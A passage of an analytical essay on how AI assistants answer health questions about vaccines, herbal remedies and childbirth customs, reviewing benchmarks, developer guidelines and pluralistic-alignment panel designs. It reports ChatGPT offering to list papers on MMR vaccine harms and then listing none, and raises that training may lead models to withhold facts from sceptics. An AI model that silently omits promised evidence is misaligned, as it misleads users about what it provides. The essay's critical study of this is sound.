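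Chen and colleagues also examined 150 wrong answers from three of the models. In 74 of them the model overgeneralised, choosing a statement that is broadly true of vaccines and ignoring the rule for the one in question. Most of the rest involved a wrong interval between doses, a wrong age group or a missed contraindication (a reason not to give the vaccine). One model's answer overlooked pregnancy as a reason not to give a vaccine made from a live, weakened virus.

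Multiple-choice scores slightly overstate what a model knows. With four options, a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer will get about a quarter of those questions right, so a score of 86 per cent corresponds to knowing about 81 per cent of the answers. The format also can't detect false balance, because a model that would tell a parent "experts disagree" about vaccines and autism still has to pick one letter. The high score on myths therefore shows that the models had the right fact available, but not how they would have presented it. The audit by Tiller and colleagues comes closer to testing that.

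Users also paste in health claims they have read and ask about them. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported a test of this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They gave 20 models false health claims, some in the casual wording of social media and some as invented advice inside real hospital discharge notes. The models accepted about 9 per cent of the claims in casual wording and 46 per cent of those in clinical wording. These models too are older than the ones people use in late 2026.

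Models may accept whatever sounds medical, because they learn from text in which clinical language usually accompanies accurate advice. But the two sets of claims also differed in content. A myth that has circulated on social media for years has attracted many rebuttals, and the models were probably trained on some of them. The researchers had invented the advice in the discharge notes, so nobody had rebutted it. A cleaner test would put the same claim into both kinds of wording.

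If wording is part of the cause, it may affect answers about remedies. One mother might type in what her grandmother told her about a leaf, while another pastes a paragraph from a seller's website that gives the plant's Latin name, a dose in milligrams per kilogram and a supposed mechanism. The evidence for the leaf is the same, but the second mother might get a less critical answer.

The most recent check is the University of Pennsylvania's informal test of October 2026. The staff asked ChatGPT about the measles vaccine itself, as well as how to persuade a relative. According to Ross, ChatGPT strongly recommended the vaccine, rejected the link with autism and explained what each ingredient was for. It kept its position when the staff pushed it. Asked what to tell a doctor in support of refusing the vaccine, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help with questions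 for the paediatrician. It did find a practice in Philadelphia that accepts unvaccinated children, but pointed out that accepting them is different from signing an exemption.

ChatGPT did worse when the staff asked for key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine. It promised to separate papers on real adverse effects from papers that later research had contradicted or journals had retracted, and then listed none. Papers on febrile seizures exist, and a parent weighing the vaccine is entitled to see them. An assistant that offers to show evidence of harm and then doesn't gives a distrustful parent a reason to discount its reassurance about autism. A handful of questions can't show how often this happens, but the replies are mild evidence that ChatGPT now rarely gives false balance about vaccines and sometimes makes the opposite error of omitting evidence of real harms.

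### Neglect of local remedies

Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Africa Health Check*, tested whether medical models overlook African herbal medicine. They collected more than 100 remedies from ten countries, recording for each the plant, the part used and the illness it is for. They then tested five open models specialised for medicine: BioMistral-7B, and the 8B and 70B versions of OpenBioLLM and UltraMedical (the numbers are billions of parameters). All five date from 2024, and none is an assistant the public commonly uses.

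Part of the test uses a Cultural Bias Score. The model sees the description of a patient with a blank for the treatment, and the researchers compare how probable it finds two ways of filling the blank, one herbal and one Western. The score is:

CBS = (items where the Western treatment is at least as probable as the herbal one) / (all items)

A score of 1 means the model never gives the herb a higher probability, and 0.5 means it does so about half the time. Without any examples or special instructions, BioMistral-7B scored about 0.73, and the smaller versions of OpenBioLLM and UltraMedical about 0.80.

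Nimo and colleagues treat a high score as bias, which is fair only if the two treatments work equally well. They say they kept a remedy only when published research showed results and safety comparable to an established drug. Few herbal remedies would pass this rule if it required proper trials, but their screening checklist let a plant qualify without safety data or a control group. They concede that the two treatments may not always be equally effective. When the drug works better, a model that prefers it is right, and for malaria the ideal score would be close to 1.

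The score may also reflect how familiar a name is. "Chloroquine" appears far more often in a language model's training data than "Spilanthes oleracea", and the model may assign the drug a higher probability as an ending for that reason alone. The measure also counts a very slight preference for the drug the same as a very strong one.

The other part of the test was multiple choice. Each question offered two herbs, one of which the researchers counted as correct, and two Western drugs, one of them irrelevant to the illness. In one version, the prompt contained only the four names and an instruction to choose the most appropriate. In another, it also gave the patient's age, sex, country and illness. UltraMedical-70B chose the correct herb 52.4 per cent of the time with this context, up from 24.6 per cent without it. The table shows how often each model chose each option when the prompt included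 the context. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the correct herb's share of the model's herb choices.

| Model | Correct herb | Wrong herb | Western treatment | Irrelevant drug | Correct share of herbs chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 49.5% | 48.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 50% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 47.9% | 37.1% | 12.3% | 2.7% | 56% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 48.9% | 37.2% | 7.3% | 6.6% | 57% |
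| UltraMedical-8B | 47.9% | 37.1% | 12.3% | 2.7% | 56% |
| UltraMedical-70B | 52.4% | 37.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 58% |

Two rows of the table are identical, which may be a copying error. The paper's text also reports a figure below 1 per cent for the irrelevant drug in every model, but the table contradicts this.

These results show less cultural knowledge than the rise from 24.6 to 52.4 per cent suggests. The version without context didn't name an illness, so models could only guess among four options, which gives 25 per cent by chance. The version with context asked which "traditional medicinal herbal plant" was most appropriate. A model that could only tell plants from drugs would therefore choose between two herbs at random and score 50 per cent. BioMistral-7B did almost exactly that. UltraMedical-70B did slightly better, but when it chose a herb, it was wrong about four times in ten.

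In a third version, Nimo and colleagues added false notes to the options, such as a claim that chloroquine had been in European folk medicine for centuries. They expected scores to stay level or drop slightly, but OpenBioLLM-70B's score rose from 48.9 to 59.2 per cent. They attributed this to the model following superficial cultural cues. A simpler explanation is that they also told the model in this version to choose the "aligned traditional remedy". It almost stopped choosing drugs, but it chose the wrong herb about as often as before.

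The larger problem is that the correct answer is always a herb. One example question, about a 25-year-old man from Cameroon with malaria, has four options: dwarf palm, chloroquine, metformin (a diabetes drug) and the herb Spilanthes oleracea, which the researchers count as correct. A doctor would choose none of them. Most of Africa gave up chloroquine as the standard malaria treatment long ago because the parasites had become resistant, and an artemisinin combination isn't among the options. The question is about what people commonly use, so a model can answer it correctly as a question about custom. But a developer who trained a model to score well on this test would teach it to recommend a herb to a man with malaria.

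The test addresses a real need. Nimo and colleagues contrast two chatbot replies to someone in Nigeria who asks about malaria, one that gives accurate but generic advice and one that mentions bitter leaf. They prefer the second, and the mother in Lagos might too. The raters in the audit by Tiller and colleagues might well mark the same reply down for naming an unproven remedy next to a proven one. Whether it deserves the lower rating depends on what else it tells her. If it mentions the tea, explains that tea doesn't replace the drugs and asks whether her son is already drinking it, it avoids both errors. It would earn no credit for this in either study, because Nimo and colleagues check only whether the model picks the herb, and Tiller and colleagues look mainly for potential harm.

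When Nimo and colleagues changed the instructions to give the small models an explicit role, BioMistral-7B's bias score fell to about 0.63, but UltraMedical-8B's preference for Western treatments grew stronger. A developer who adds an instruction to respect local medicine should therefore test it on each model before relying on it.

Countries are also a rough substitute for cultures. The researchers point out that Yoruba and Hausa families in Nigeria use different plants. A test organised by country can't detect whether a model's answers reflect that difference. There also seems to be no published count of how often assistants dismiss customs such as the month indoors, a mistake that would lie in an answer's tone or in what it leaves out.

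### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Developers write down some of what they want their models to do in these conversations, OpenAI in its *Model Spec* and Anthropic in its constitution. Both companies use these documents in training, but a model can still break the rules in them.

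OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree on how to handle clear evidence. OpenAI tells its models to describe significant views fairly, make clear how well the evidence supports each, and avoid false balance. Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, it wants Claude to say so plainly, even to people who won't welcome it. This is close to the rule that feedback may shape an assistant's values but not what it states as fact.

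OpenAI used to be more reluctant to contradict users. The first version of its *Model Spec*, from May 2024, included a rule against trying to change anyone's mind. If a user believed that the Earth is flat, for example, the model was to state the scientific consensus and let the matter rest if the user insisted. Letting the matter rest does little harm in that case, but if a father believes that measles is harmless, it could seriously harm his son. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't decided how far a duty to the facts should extend to persuading people. Under later versions, the model should seek the truth together with the user and must not pursue an agenda of its own.

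Anthropic also tells Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when its conclusions conflict with those of an official scientific or government body. This instruction is useful in the United States at present, where the CDC's page on autism contradicts the research. But a model that is allowed to contradict an agency can also do so when the agency is right, and in the Mount Sinai test models often failed to recognise false medical advice. The instruction is safest when the model can cite the studies it relies on.

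Both companies want users to make their own decisions. Anthropic asks Claude to generally favor people's autonomy when they want to do something legal that endangers only themselves. By that standard, Claude should give information and then help to an adult who prefers ginger to tablets for her own nausea. But the questions about bitter-leaf tea, kajal and the measles vaccine all concern a child, and the vaccine decision also affects the baby next door. Respect for autonomy doesn't settle how firmly an assistant should advise a parent, because others bear most of the risk of the parent's decision.

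The guidance on culture is more general still. OpenAI accepts that ideas of objectivity vary between cultures, lets developers and users customise the assistant, and asks for reasonable defaults otherwise. Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Both aims are sensible, but a model could meet either one whether or not it asked the mother in Lagos about the tea. She hasn't mentioned any tea, and an assistant that assumes a Nigerian family uses herbs may be wrong and may offend her. Asking whether her son is taking anything else would give her a chance to mention the tea without assuming she uses it.

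Anthropic's guidance on honesty comes closer to addressing traditional medicine. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that Claude is describing a practice. Anthropic asks for more care with alternative medicine, where people could be harmed. The distinction is useful. A student who asks what Ayurveda teaches about turmeric wants a description and doesn't need a lecture on clinical trials. A father who asks how much turmeric to give his daughter for an infection will act on the answer, so the assistant has to tell him whether turmeric works for the infection.

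### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, turns general aims like these into something a developer can score. It contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them artificial. For each one, physicians wrote a list of things that a good answer should or shouldn't contain and gave each item between −10 and 10 points. Altogether 262 physicians took part, with experience of practice in 60 countries. A second AI model reads the assistant's answer and decides which items it meets. The score for a conversation is:

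score = (points for all items the answer meets) / (total of the positive points)

Some of the conversations test whether a model asks for missing context, expresses uncertainty or adapts its advice to the resources and diseases in the user's region, all of which matter when someone asks about a home remedy.

In an invented scoring list for a question about a herbal tea for a child's fever, an answer gets 10 points for naming the signs that mean the child needs a doctor at once, 5 for asking what is in the tea and 5 for speaking respectfully of the grandmother who makes it. It loses 8 points for presenting the tea as an equal alternative to medical treatment. A warm answer that does all four scores (10 + 5 + 5 − 8) / 20 = 0.60. A curt answer that only names the danger signs scores 10 / 20 = 0.50. The answer with the false balance scores higher because the 10 points for courtesy and for asking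 about the ingredients outweigh the 8-point penalty.

A developer can avoid this by scoring accuracy and communication separately, which HealthBench allows, and by not letting other points offset a dangerous claim, however many there are. The method is still clearly better than asking raters which of two answers they prefer. Each item states what the physicians were judging, so a developer can see whether an answer failed on accuracy or communication. Its main limit for traditional medicine is that physicians write the lists. They can specify which danger signs matter, but may not know what a respectful answer about the month indoors would include, or which plants a family means by a local name.

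### Comparing the rules with the tests

None of the tests measures how well a model follows its developer's rules, so any comparison has to be indirect. The five chatbots in the audit by Tiller and colleagues came from five different companies, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules cover only one of the chatbots. The audit took place the month OpenAI published a major revision of the *Model Spec*, too soon for it to have had much effect. Neither company's rules cover the medical models that Nimo and colleagues tested.

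With those limits in mind, the models seem to follow the rule on clear evidence most closely when answering vaccine myths. They scored 93 per cent on myths in VaxEval and gave their better answers on vaccines in the audit, and ChatGPT did well on vaccine myths in Penn's informal test. Health agencies, journalists and doctors have stated the right answers thousands of times, so a model doesn't have to weigh any evidence itself.

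An instruction to speak plainly when the evidence is clear works only if the model correctly identifies clear evidence. It gives little protection when nobody has summarised the evidence and the model has to weigh it. A model that mistakes invented advice in a discharge note for established medicine will apply the instruction to that error and state the advice plainly. Access to good sources might fix this, but rewording the instruction wouldn't. Chen and colleagues recommend connecting vaccine chatbots to the immunisation guidelines of the user's own country, with automatic checks on ages and intervals. No such source exists for most home remedies.

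ChatGPT's record on autonomy in Penn's test is mixed. It helped the supposed parent find a practice that would see her unvaccinated child, which respects her right to decide. But it omitted papers on side effects, which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's rule against steering users, including by leaving out relevant facts. The omission may have been an ordinary mistake, or training may have made the model less likely to give a sceptic material that could support her doubts. A developer could test this by asking for papers on the side effects of vaccines and of less contested medicines, such as antibiotics, and comparing how often the model provides them.

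The written rules give the least guidance on untested remedies. Both companies tell their models to be honest about uncertainty, but a model can do that and still say there is "no evidence" for a remedy, which could mean that it failed a trial or never had one. A useful rule would require the model to say which, to avoid presenting an untested remedy as an equal option, and to find out whether the user is taking the remedy alongside treatment or instead of it.

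A developer could test that rule with questions about remedies that have good evidence behind them, such as honey for a four-year-old's cough, and remedies that are harmful, ineffective or untested. A model with a fixed preference for herbs, or for drugs, would do badly on part of the test. The questions would come in pairs, one mentioning the remedy and one giving only the family's country and the illness. Raters would record separately whether the answer described the evidence correctly, whether it dealt with substitution and whether it treated the family with respect. VITAL, a benchmark of how well models reflect differing views on health questions, tests some of the questions about values, but its scores can't show whether an answer about a plant is true.

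## Who should judge which part of a health answer

A developer who scores accuracy and respect separately still has to decide who gives each score. Researchers have proposed several ways to build the views of many groups into a model. These methods suit questions of value, but they can go badly wrong when people disagree about a fact.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. If a user asked whether a new mother has to rest indoors for a month, the model's answer would explain that some families keep the custom strictly, some relax it and others have given it up.

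A steerable model adopts a particular view on request, so the mother could ask it to answer as someone who keeps the custom. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can turn into stereotypes. "Chinese", for example, covers families who wouldn't let a new mother wash her hair and families who have never kept the month.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60 per cent of women in a city would keep the month, the model recommends it in 60 per cent of conversations. This helps a researcher test a survey before paying for real respondents. It helps a mother much less, because she asks once and gets one view drawn at random.

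Ordinary training seems to reduce this last kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after developers tuned them to be helpful, and nearly all of the tuned versions matched the spread of human survey answers less closely. Chandak and colleagues found that the models they tested mostly repeated one answer, and were no less consistent in the cases that divided physicians most. In the median case, the physicians' disagreement was equivalent to a split of 18 to 7.

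The roadmap's definition of a reasonable answer causes problems for health questions. It accepts an answer if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Public agreement is a fair test for views about the month indoors, but it would also admit the claim that a vaccine causes autism if three people in ten believed it. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the risk of false balance. They allow extra restrictions, for example for safety, and suggest that a model state the support or certainty behind each answer. A simpler fix would be to apply the public agreement test only to questions of values.

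### VITAL and EthosAgents

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested all three kinds of pluralism on health questions. They gathered items from existing surveys, polls and collections of moral dilemmas, then used a language model to discard those that were unrelated to health or didn't divide opinion. This left 13,601 short descriptions of situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. Human annotators checked a tenth of the items and judged about 80 per cent of that sample to be about health.

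The instructions for that filter gave "Washing hands regularly to prevent infection" as an example to discard and "Abstain from vaccination" as one to keep. There is strong evidence for both hand washing and vaccination, but people argue more about vaccination, so the filter selects for public disagreement, whatever its cause.

In the finished dataset, "Abstain from vaccination" comes with three values: health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. To measure Overton pluralism, a second model checks each sentence of an answer for these values. An answer that discusses health and autonomy but not the duty to protect others covers two of the three, or 67 per cent. The steerable score is the share of items on which the model keeps to the value or group it was asked to represent. For distributional items, the score is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's spread of answers and a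 target spread. For a poll question, the target is the spread of answers that people in a particular country gave.

None of these scores depends on whether the answer is true. A reply could tell a parent that vaccines cause autism and still cover all three values by discussing her child's health, her autonomy and her duty to others.

Shetty and colleagues compared Modular Pluralism with simple prompting, in which they added one sentence asking the model to reflect diverse values and perspectives. In Modular Pluralism, several "community" models each comment on the situation, and a main model summarises their comments. The table gives the percentage of values covered by seven of the tuned models, and results for EthosAgents, a later method.

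| Main model | No special prompt | Prompt for diverse values | Community models | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

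Prompting with the single sentence beat the community models in every row. With ChatGPT (the old GPT-3.5 Turbo), the prompted answers covered 32.2 per cent of the values, compared with 18.1 per cent for the community system. But these answers were longer, averaging 11.6 sentences against 5.2, which gave them more chances to match a value. The community system covered slightly more values per sentence. Human judges also rated it more favourably relative to prompting than an AI judge did.

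The six main community models were trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media, so they don't represent communities in the ordinary sense. Shetty and colleagues also tried cultural models, one each for North America, South America, Asia, Europe and Oceania, but these raised coverage only slightly. There was none for Africa, so the mother in Lagos would have had no model meant to represent her.

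*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduced EthosAgents, which replaces the community models with invented personas. For each situation, a model creates six personas, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One example is a "Public Health Steward" who cares about collective wellbeing and reasons as a utilitarian. A model then comments on the situation as each persona, and the main model combines the comments.

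EthosAgents did very well with Qwen2.5-7B, covering 44.3 per cent of the values, but with ChatGPT it covered 21.1 per cent, less than ChatGPT covered without any help. Zhong and colleagues left the simple prompt out of their comparison. With it included, EthosAgents has the best score in three rows of the table and is beaten in four. One of those three results is doubtful, because another table in the paper gives 25.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B instead of 42.7. Zhong and colleagues do report that EthosAgents had the best steerable scores for almost every model and the lowest Jensen–Shannon distances for all of them.

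It's unclear how much of the gain comes from having several points of view. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single persona reached 38.0 per cent, which accounts for nearly half of the improvement over the plain model. Invented personas also add no information beyond what is already in the model. They can bring autonomy into an answer, but not the fact that families in one district use the same name for two different plants.

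*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to give several views by itself, without a separate summarising model. It is often still unclear whose views a method should represent. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists many studies that name the intended kind of pluralism but don't specify any group of people to compare the model with.

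### When a false belief counts as an opinion

Suppose that 30 per cent of a population believes that a vaccine causes autism and 70 per cent doesn't. Let P be the population's spread of answers, (0.3, 0.7), let Q be the model's, and let M be the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon distance, with base-2 logarithms, is:

√( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

Each sum runs over the two possible answers. The distance is 0 if the model and the population match exactly, and 1 if they have no answer in common.

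A model that always denies the link has Q = (0, 1), so M is (0.15, 0.85). The first sum is:

0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.15) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.85) = 0.300 − 0.196 = 0.104

The answer that the model never gives adds nothing to the second sum, which leaves log₂(1/0.85) = 0.234. Adding half of each sum gives 0.052 + 0.117 = 0.169, and the square root of that is about 0.41.

If a model asserts the link in 30 per cent of its answers, P, Q and M are identical, every logarithm is log₂(1) = 0, and the distance is 0. If it asserts the link in 10 per cent, the distance is about 0.22. By this measure, a developer could nearly halve the model's error by having it falsely assert the link to one parent in ten.

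Polls often mix questions of fact with questions of opinion, so a developer who trained a model to match a whole poll would reward it for repeating common errors. This is a risk of the metric but not a known mistake in VITAL, since the distributional examples that Shetty and colleagues print are about opinions and choices, such as whether coronavirus restrictions went far enough.

A model can describe a spread of beliefs without reproducing it in its own answers. "About 30 per cent" is the correct answer when someone asks how many people believe in the link, but the percentage is irrelevant when a parent asks whether the link exists.

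### Evidence bodies for facts, panels for values

One way to avoid this failure is to turn the common rule into a division of work, in which bodies that review evidence decide the facts and panels decide the values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend a similar arrangement, with a fixed floor that includes factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and room above it for pluralism in language, conventions and legitimate value trade-offs.

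The case for this division is strong. If a panel is wrong about a vaccine, children in its own community can fall ill. A vote also gives only a total, while a review body publishes the studies it used and its reasons for trusting them, so outsiders can find its mistakes.

The division works fairly well for vaccines, because many research groups have studied them for decades. Choosing which body should judge the facts is harder. If a developer had chosen the CDC in 2024, by the end of 2025 the CDC would have been disputing the research on vaccines and autism. The developer can reduce this risk by choosing bodies based on their methods, using several from different countries, and requiring each to cite the studies behind its conclusion.

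Review bodies also make value judgments, as the problem of inductive risk shows, and physicians don't all share the same values. In a study by Chandak and colleagues, eight physicians labelled which values each choice in a dilemma promoted or violated, and pairs agreed on only 59 per cent of the labels. So a panel should see the trade-offs in a vaccine schedule even if it has no say over the effectiveness figures.

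Traditional medicine is harder to fit into the scheme. Review bodies have no evidence to assess for most home remedies, and the people who know how families prepare and use these remedies would judge only questions of values.

### What community members know

Fieldwork with health chatbots gives some idea of how much such knowledge matters. In *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?*, Deva, Ramani and colleagues (2025) studied a reproductive health chatbot with the Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health organisation in Mumbai. The title, roughly "Does family planning happen after marriage?", mixes Hindi with English, as many users do. Emory University (2025) reports that the chatbot therefore supports this mixture, and that users asked mostly about pregnancy and reproduction, including contraception.

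The chatbot wrote fluently but missed much of the context. *OpenBloom* (2026) reports that it struggled with culturally complicated cases even after extensive work on its instructions, and that it gave advice on contraception as though a woman decided alone, when in many of these families she doesn't. *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?* also reports that "culture" was hard to define.

Local words cause more basic errors. Humayun, Zubair and Mustafa (2025), in *Between Myths and Metaphors*, cite a case from the Indian study in which *rokna*, used for contraception, was confused with *rukna*, used for miscarriage. They collected more such language at a charitable hospital in Lahore, where they observed 40 consultations and held 22 interviews and five focus groups. They turned this language into 71 prompts and tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with a gynaecologist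 rating the answers. The models had trouble with myths and with words that have several meanings or whose meaning has shifted. In another Pakistani study, *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), participants said "after marriage" when they meant pregnancy, so anyone who took the phrase literally would answer the wrong question.

Community members also know which wording is insulting. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues (2025) put 330 HealthBench questions to Myna Bolo, the foundation's chatbot, which answered 244 of them. One question came from a woman whose period was almost two weeks late. Myna Bolo suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance", while the scoring list called for recommending a test if she was sexually active. In a community where sex before marriage is taboo, Myna Bolo's wording gives an unmarried woman the same advice without accusing her of having had sex.

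Other answers lost points because the facts vary from place to place. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo named low-mercury fish that people eat in India, such as rohu and katla, but the list required American ones. When asked what an IUD costs, it gave Indian prices, but the list required prices in dollars and a mention of American insurance. A panel that could judge only tone could not have corrected either error in the list.

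Local reviewers can be too generous, though. The two who defended Myna Bolo's answers were co-authors of the study who worked with the organisation that made the chatbot. Dey and colleagues describe the scoring list's examples of high-mercury fish to avoid as largely American, but people in India also eat shark and tuna. In a more serious case, a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier and cried every day asked for medicines, "maybe herbal". Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to see a doctor, but it did not name antidepressants, which the scoring list called for.

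Dey and colleagues reply that these drugs need a prescription and that the chatbot's makers designed it not to recommend any. That's a fair reason not to tell her which drug to take. But wherever she lives, she also needs to know that depression after childbirth is treatable and that tea isn't a substitute for treatment. Local women can judge whether the answer should mention tea, but their opinion doesn't affect whether tea treats depression.

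### Panels that judge everything

A more radical proposal would give panels the final word on facts too, because people disagree about what counts as evidence. One argument for it starts from epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone as a knower. A nurse commits it if prejudice leads her to ignore a healer's report that a leaf made three children ill. It can also happen without prejudice, when clinical language has no words for a patient's experience, so a woman who says that cold has entered her joints may leave without anyone understanding what hurts.

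Defenders of Indigenous knowledge also argue that funding affects which remedies are considered tested. Review bodies mostly read journals, and research funders decide what evidence reaches them. A people may have observed a plant's effects for generations without ever being able to afford a trial. On this view, people who call the remedy "untested" are mistaking a lack of research funding for a lack of knowledge.

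The proposal has some historical support. When French colonial teams injected villagers in Central Africa against sleeping sickness, the official experts were wrong about the drugs, and the villagers could see people going blind after the injections. A vote in the villages would probably have stopped the campaign.

There is also a mathematical argument that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Enlarging a panel therefore makes its majority more accurate if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate otherwise.

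This explains why votes work better for some claims than for others. Mothers are likely to be right about a tea's quick, common effects, and they judge largely from separate experiences. Experience is a poor guide to rare harm from a vaccine, and the judgments of people who have heard the same rumour aren't independent. A panel recruited in a county where the rumour is common would make the false answer official. The proposal gives no grounds for excluding such a county, since its residents also count as a community.

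The argument from epistemic injustice doesn't really support a vote, either. The nurse wronged the healer by giving her report less weight than it deserved, and she can correct this by investigating the leaf. A vote would let a majority ignore the healer again. Likewise, the villagers in Central Africa were right because they had seen what the injections did, and they would still have been right even if most of their neighbours had disagreed.

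The way a panel combines its members' ratings can make matters worse. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for turning the ratings j₁ to jₙ of an answer into one score:

w = ( (1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0, this is the ordinary average. As α grows, low ratings count for more, until only the lowest rating matters. Suppose ten people rate two answers about the month indoors. Seven give answer A an 8, and three, who keep the custom, give it a 2. All ten give answer B a 6. Answer A has the higher average, 6.2 to 6.0, but answer B wins by 6 to 2 if only the lowest rating counts. For a question about how to speak to a minority, answer B is surely the better choice.

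Suppose ten people rate two sentences about a vaccine. Nine give "this vaccine does not cause autism" a 9 and one gives it a 1, while all ten give "experts disagree" a 5. The average favours the true sentence, by 8.2 to 5. If only the lowest rating counts, the sentence that creates false balance scores higher, by 5 to 1. Using the lowest rating protects a minority from insult, but it also lets one mistaken person block a fact, so a developer can't safely use the same rule to judge both insult and accuracy.

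### Challenges without votes

Panels can also help judge facts without voting on them. Members may challenge any factual claim if they give a reason, and whoever is responsible for the claim must answer, regardless of how many people agree with the challenge.

The philosopher Helen Longino gives the best-known argument for this approach. She holds that scientific claims become objective by surviving criticism from people who start from different assumptions, because a group that shares an assumption seldom notices it. The criticism has to be public, the people criticised have to respond to it, and both sides need some shared standards. Arguments should also be judged on their merits, whatever the speaker's status. Douglas calls the result interactive objectivity and distinguishes it from agreement among people who never discussed the matter, which is all that a poll of a panel can show.

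Someone might challenge a claim by submitting a short form with the claim, the reason for doubting it and what would settle the question. The reviewers then correct the claim, look for more evidence, or reject the challenge and publish their reasons.

This could greatly improve answers about traditional medicine. Suppose an assistant calls a tea harmless, and a market trader on the panel objects that sellers in her town use the same name for a second plant, which makes people sick. She may be the only one of a hundred members who knows this, so she would lose any vote. But a botanist can check the plant, and if the trader is right, the answer has to change. Participants in *'Socheton'* (2025), a study of reproductive care in Bangladesh, wanted this sort of role, helping to collect and select the knowledge that a health tool uses.

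A parent who objects that a vaccine answer leaves out febrile seizures has found a real omission, and the challenge would succeed. A man who says the vaccine made his nephew autistic would fail, because he has shown only that one event followed the other, and researchers have already studied the possible link in millions of children. The reviewers should tell him this and explain how the researchers compared vaccinated children with others. If thirty members make the same objection without new evidence, the answer stays the same.

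The weakness is that experts still decide which reasons are good, and they can dismiss a challenge as easily as the nurse dismissed the healer. It helps to publish their replies and to let a reviewer from another institution hear appeals. The developer can also count how often challenges from each group succeed. If a group's challenges almost never succeed, the group may often be mistaken or the reviewers may not be listening, and someone outside the process should find out which.

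A campaign could also submit the same claim about autism every week. Requiring new evidence before a rejected challenge can be resubmitted would limit this, though it would sometimes turn away a person who is right but can't yet show it.

No one seems to have tested this arrangement on a health assistant, so nobody knows whether members would use it or what it would cost. It still looks better than the alternatives because it protects facts from being outvoted, as the division of work does, and also uses the local knowledge that the division wastes.

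### Who speaks for a community

The people who most readily speak for a community may not be the people an answer affects. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) studied community health workers in rural India who talk with women about family planning. One worker said, "If the husband agrees, then the whole family becomes easy to work with." A developer who recruited a panel through heads of households would hear from husbands and might record their opinions as the community's.

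Women may want answers that elders in their household would not approve. In *Designing Around Stigma*, participants valued the Pakistani chatbot partly because it was private and they could ask it questions they couldn't easily ask their families. One was glad that it contradicted myths her family believed. If the developer had asked her elders to approve the answers, they might have removed the ones she found most useful.

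This complicates the criticism that the Mumbai chatbot ignored how families decide. If an assistant assumes a woman decides alone, she may be unable to follow its advice, but telling her to consult her husband may strengthen his control over the decision. The assistant can instead ask who else has a say and whether she wants them involved, and tell her which methods need someone else's cooperation. The facts about each method stay the same whatever she answers.

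A panel on the month indoors after childbirth should include women who kept the custom gladly, women who kept it under pressure and women who refused, as well as the mothers-in-law who enforce it. Members should give their ratings privately before any discussion, because a young mother might not contradict an elder in front of others. The developer should also record the ratings by age, sex and experience of the custom, because a panel described only as "40 per cent South Asian" may include no one who has recently given birth.

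Recording subgroups takes more people than developers might expect. If a group is evenly divided, the margin of error for a random sample of n people from it is about:

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

With 100 people, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If only ten of them are young mothers, the margin for them is 31 points, and the developer can barely distinguish an even split from a four-to-one majority. A reasonable estimate for each of five subgroups would take about 500 people. A factual challenge, however, needs only one trader who knows the plant.

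The developer's choice of question also matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the habit of adding up many people's preferences, because this hides their disagreements about the underlying values. It recommends that people agree on norms for each AI system instead. A panel that can't agree on whether a new mother should stay indoors could still agree that an assistant should ask what she wants before it comments on the custom, and should always tell her which symptoms mean she has to leave the house and see a doctor.

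## Composing an answer: four worked cases

A panel can improve an assistant over months, but a parent with a feverish child needs an answer today. The evidence so far suggests a short procedure for questions about a remedy, a vaccine or a custom:

1. Check for urgent danger.
2. Say what researchers know about the effect and the harm.
3. Ask whether the practice replaces other care or accompanies it.
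4. Name the choice that depends on values, and leave it to the person.
5. Offer a way to keep what matters in the custom.

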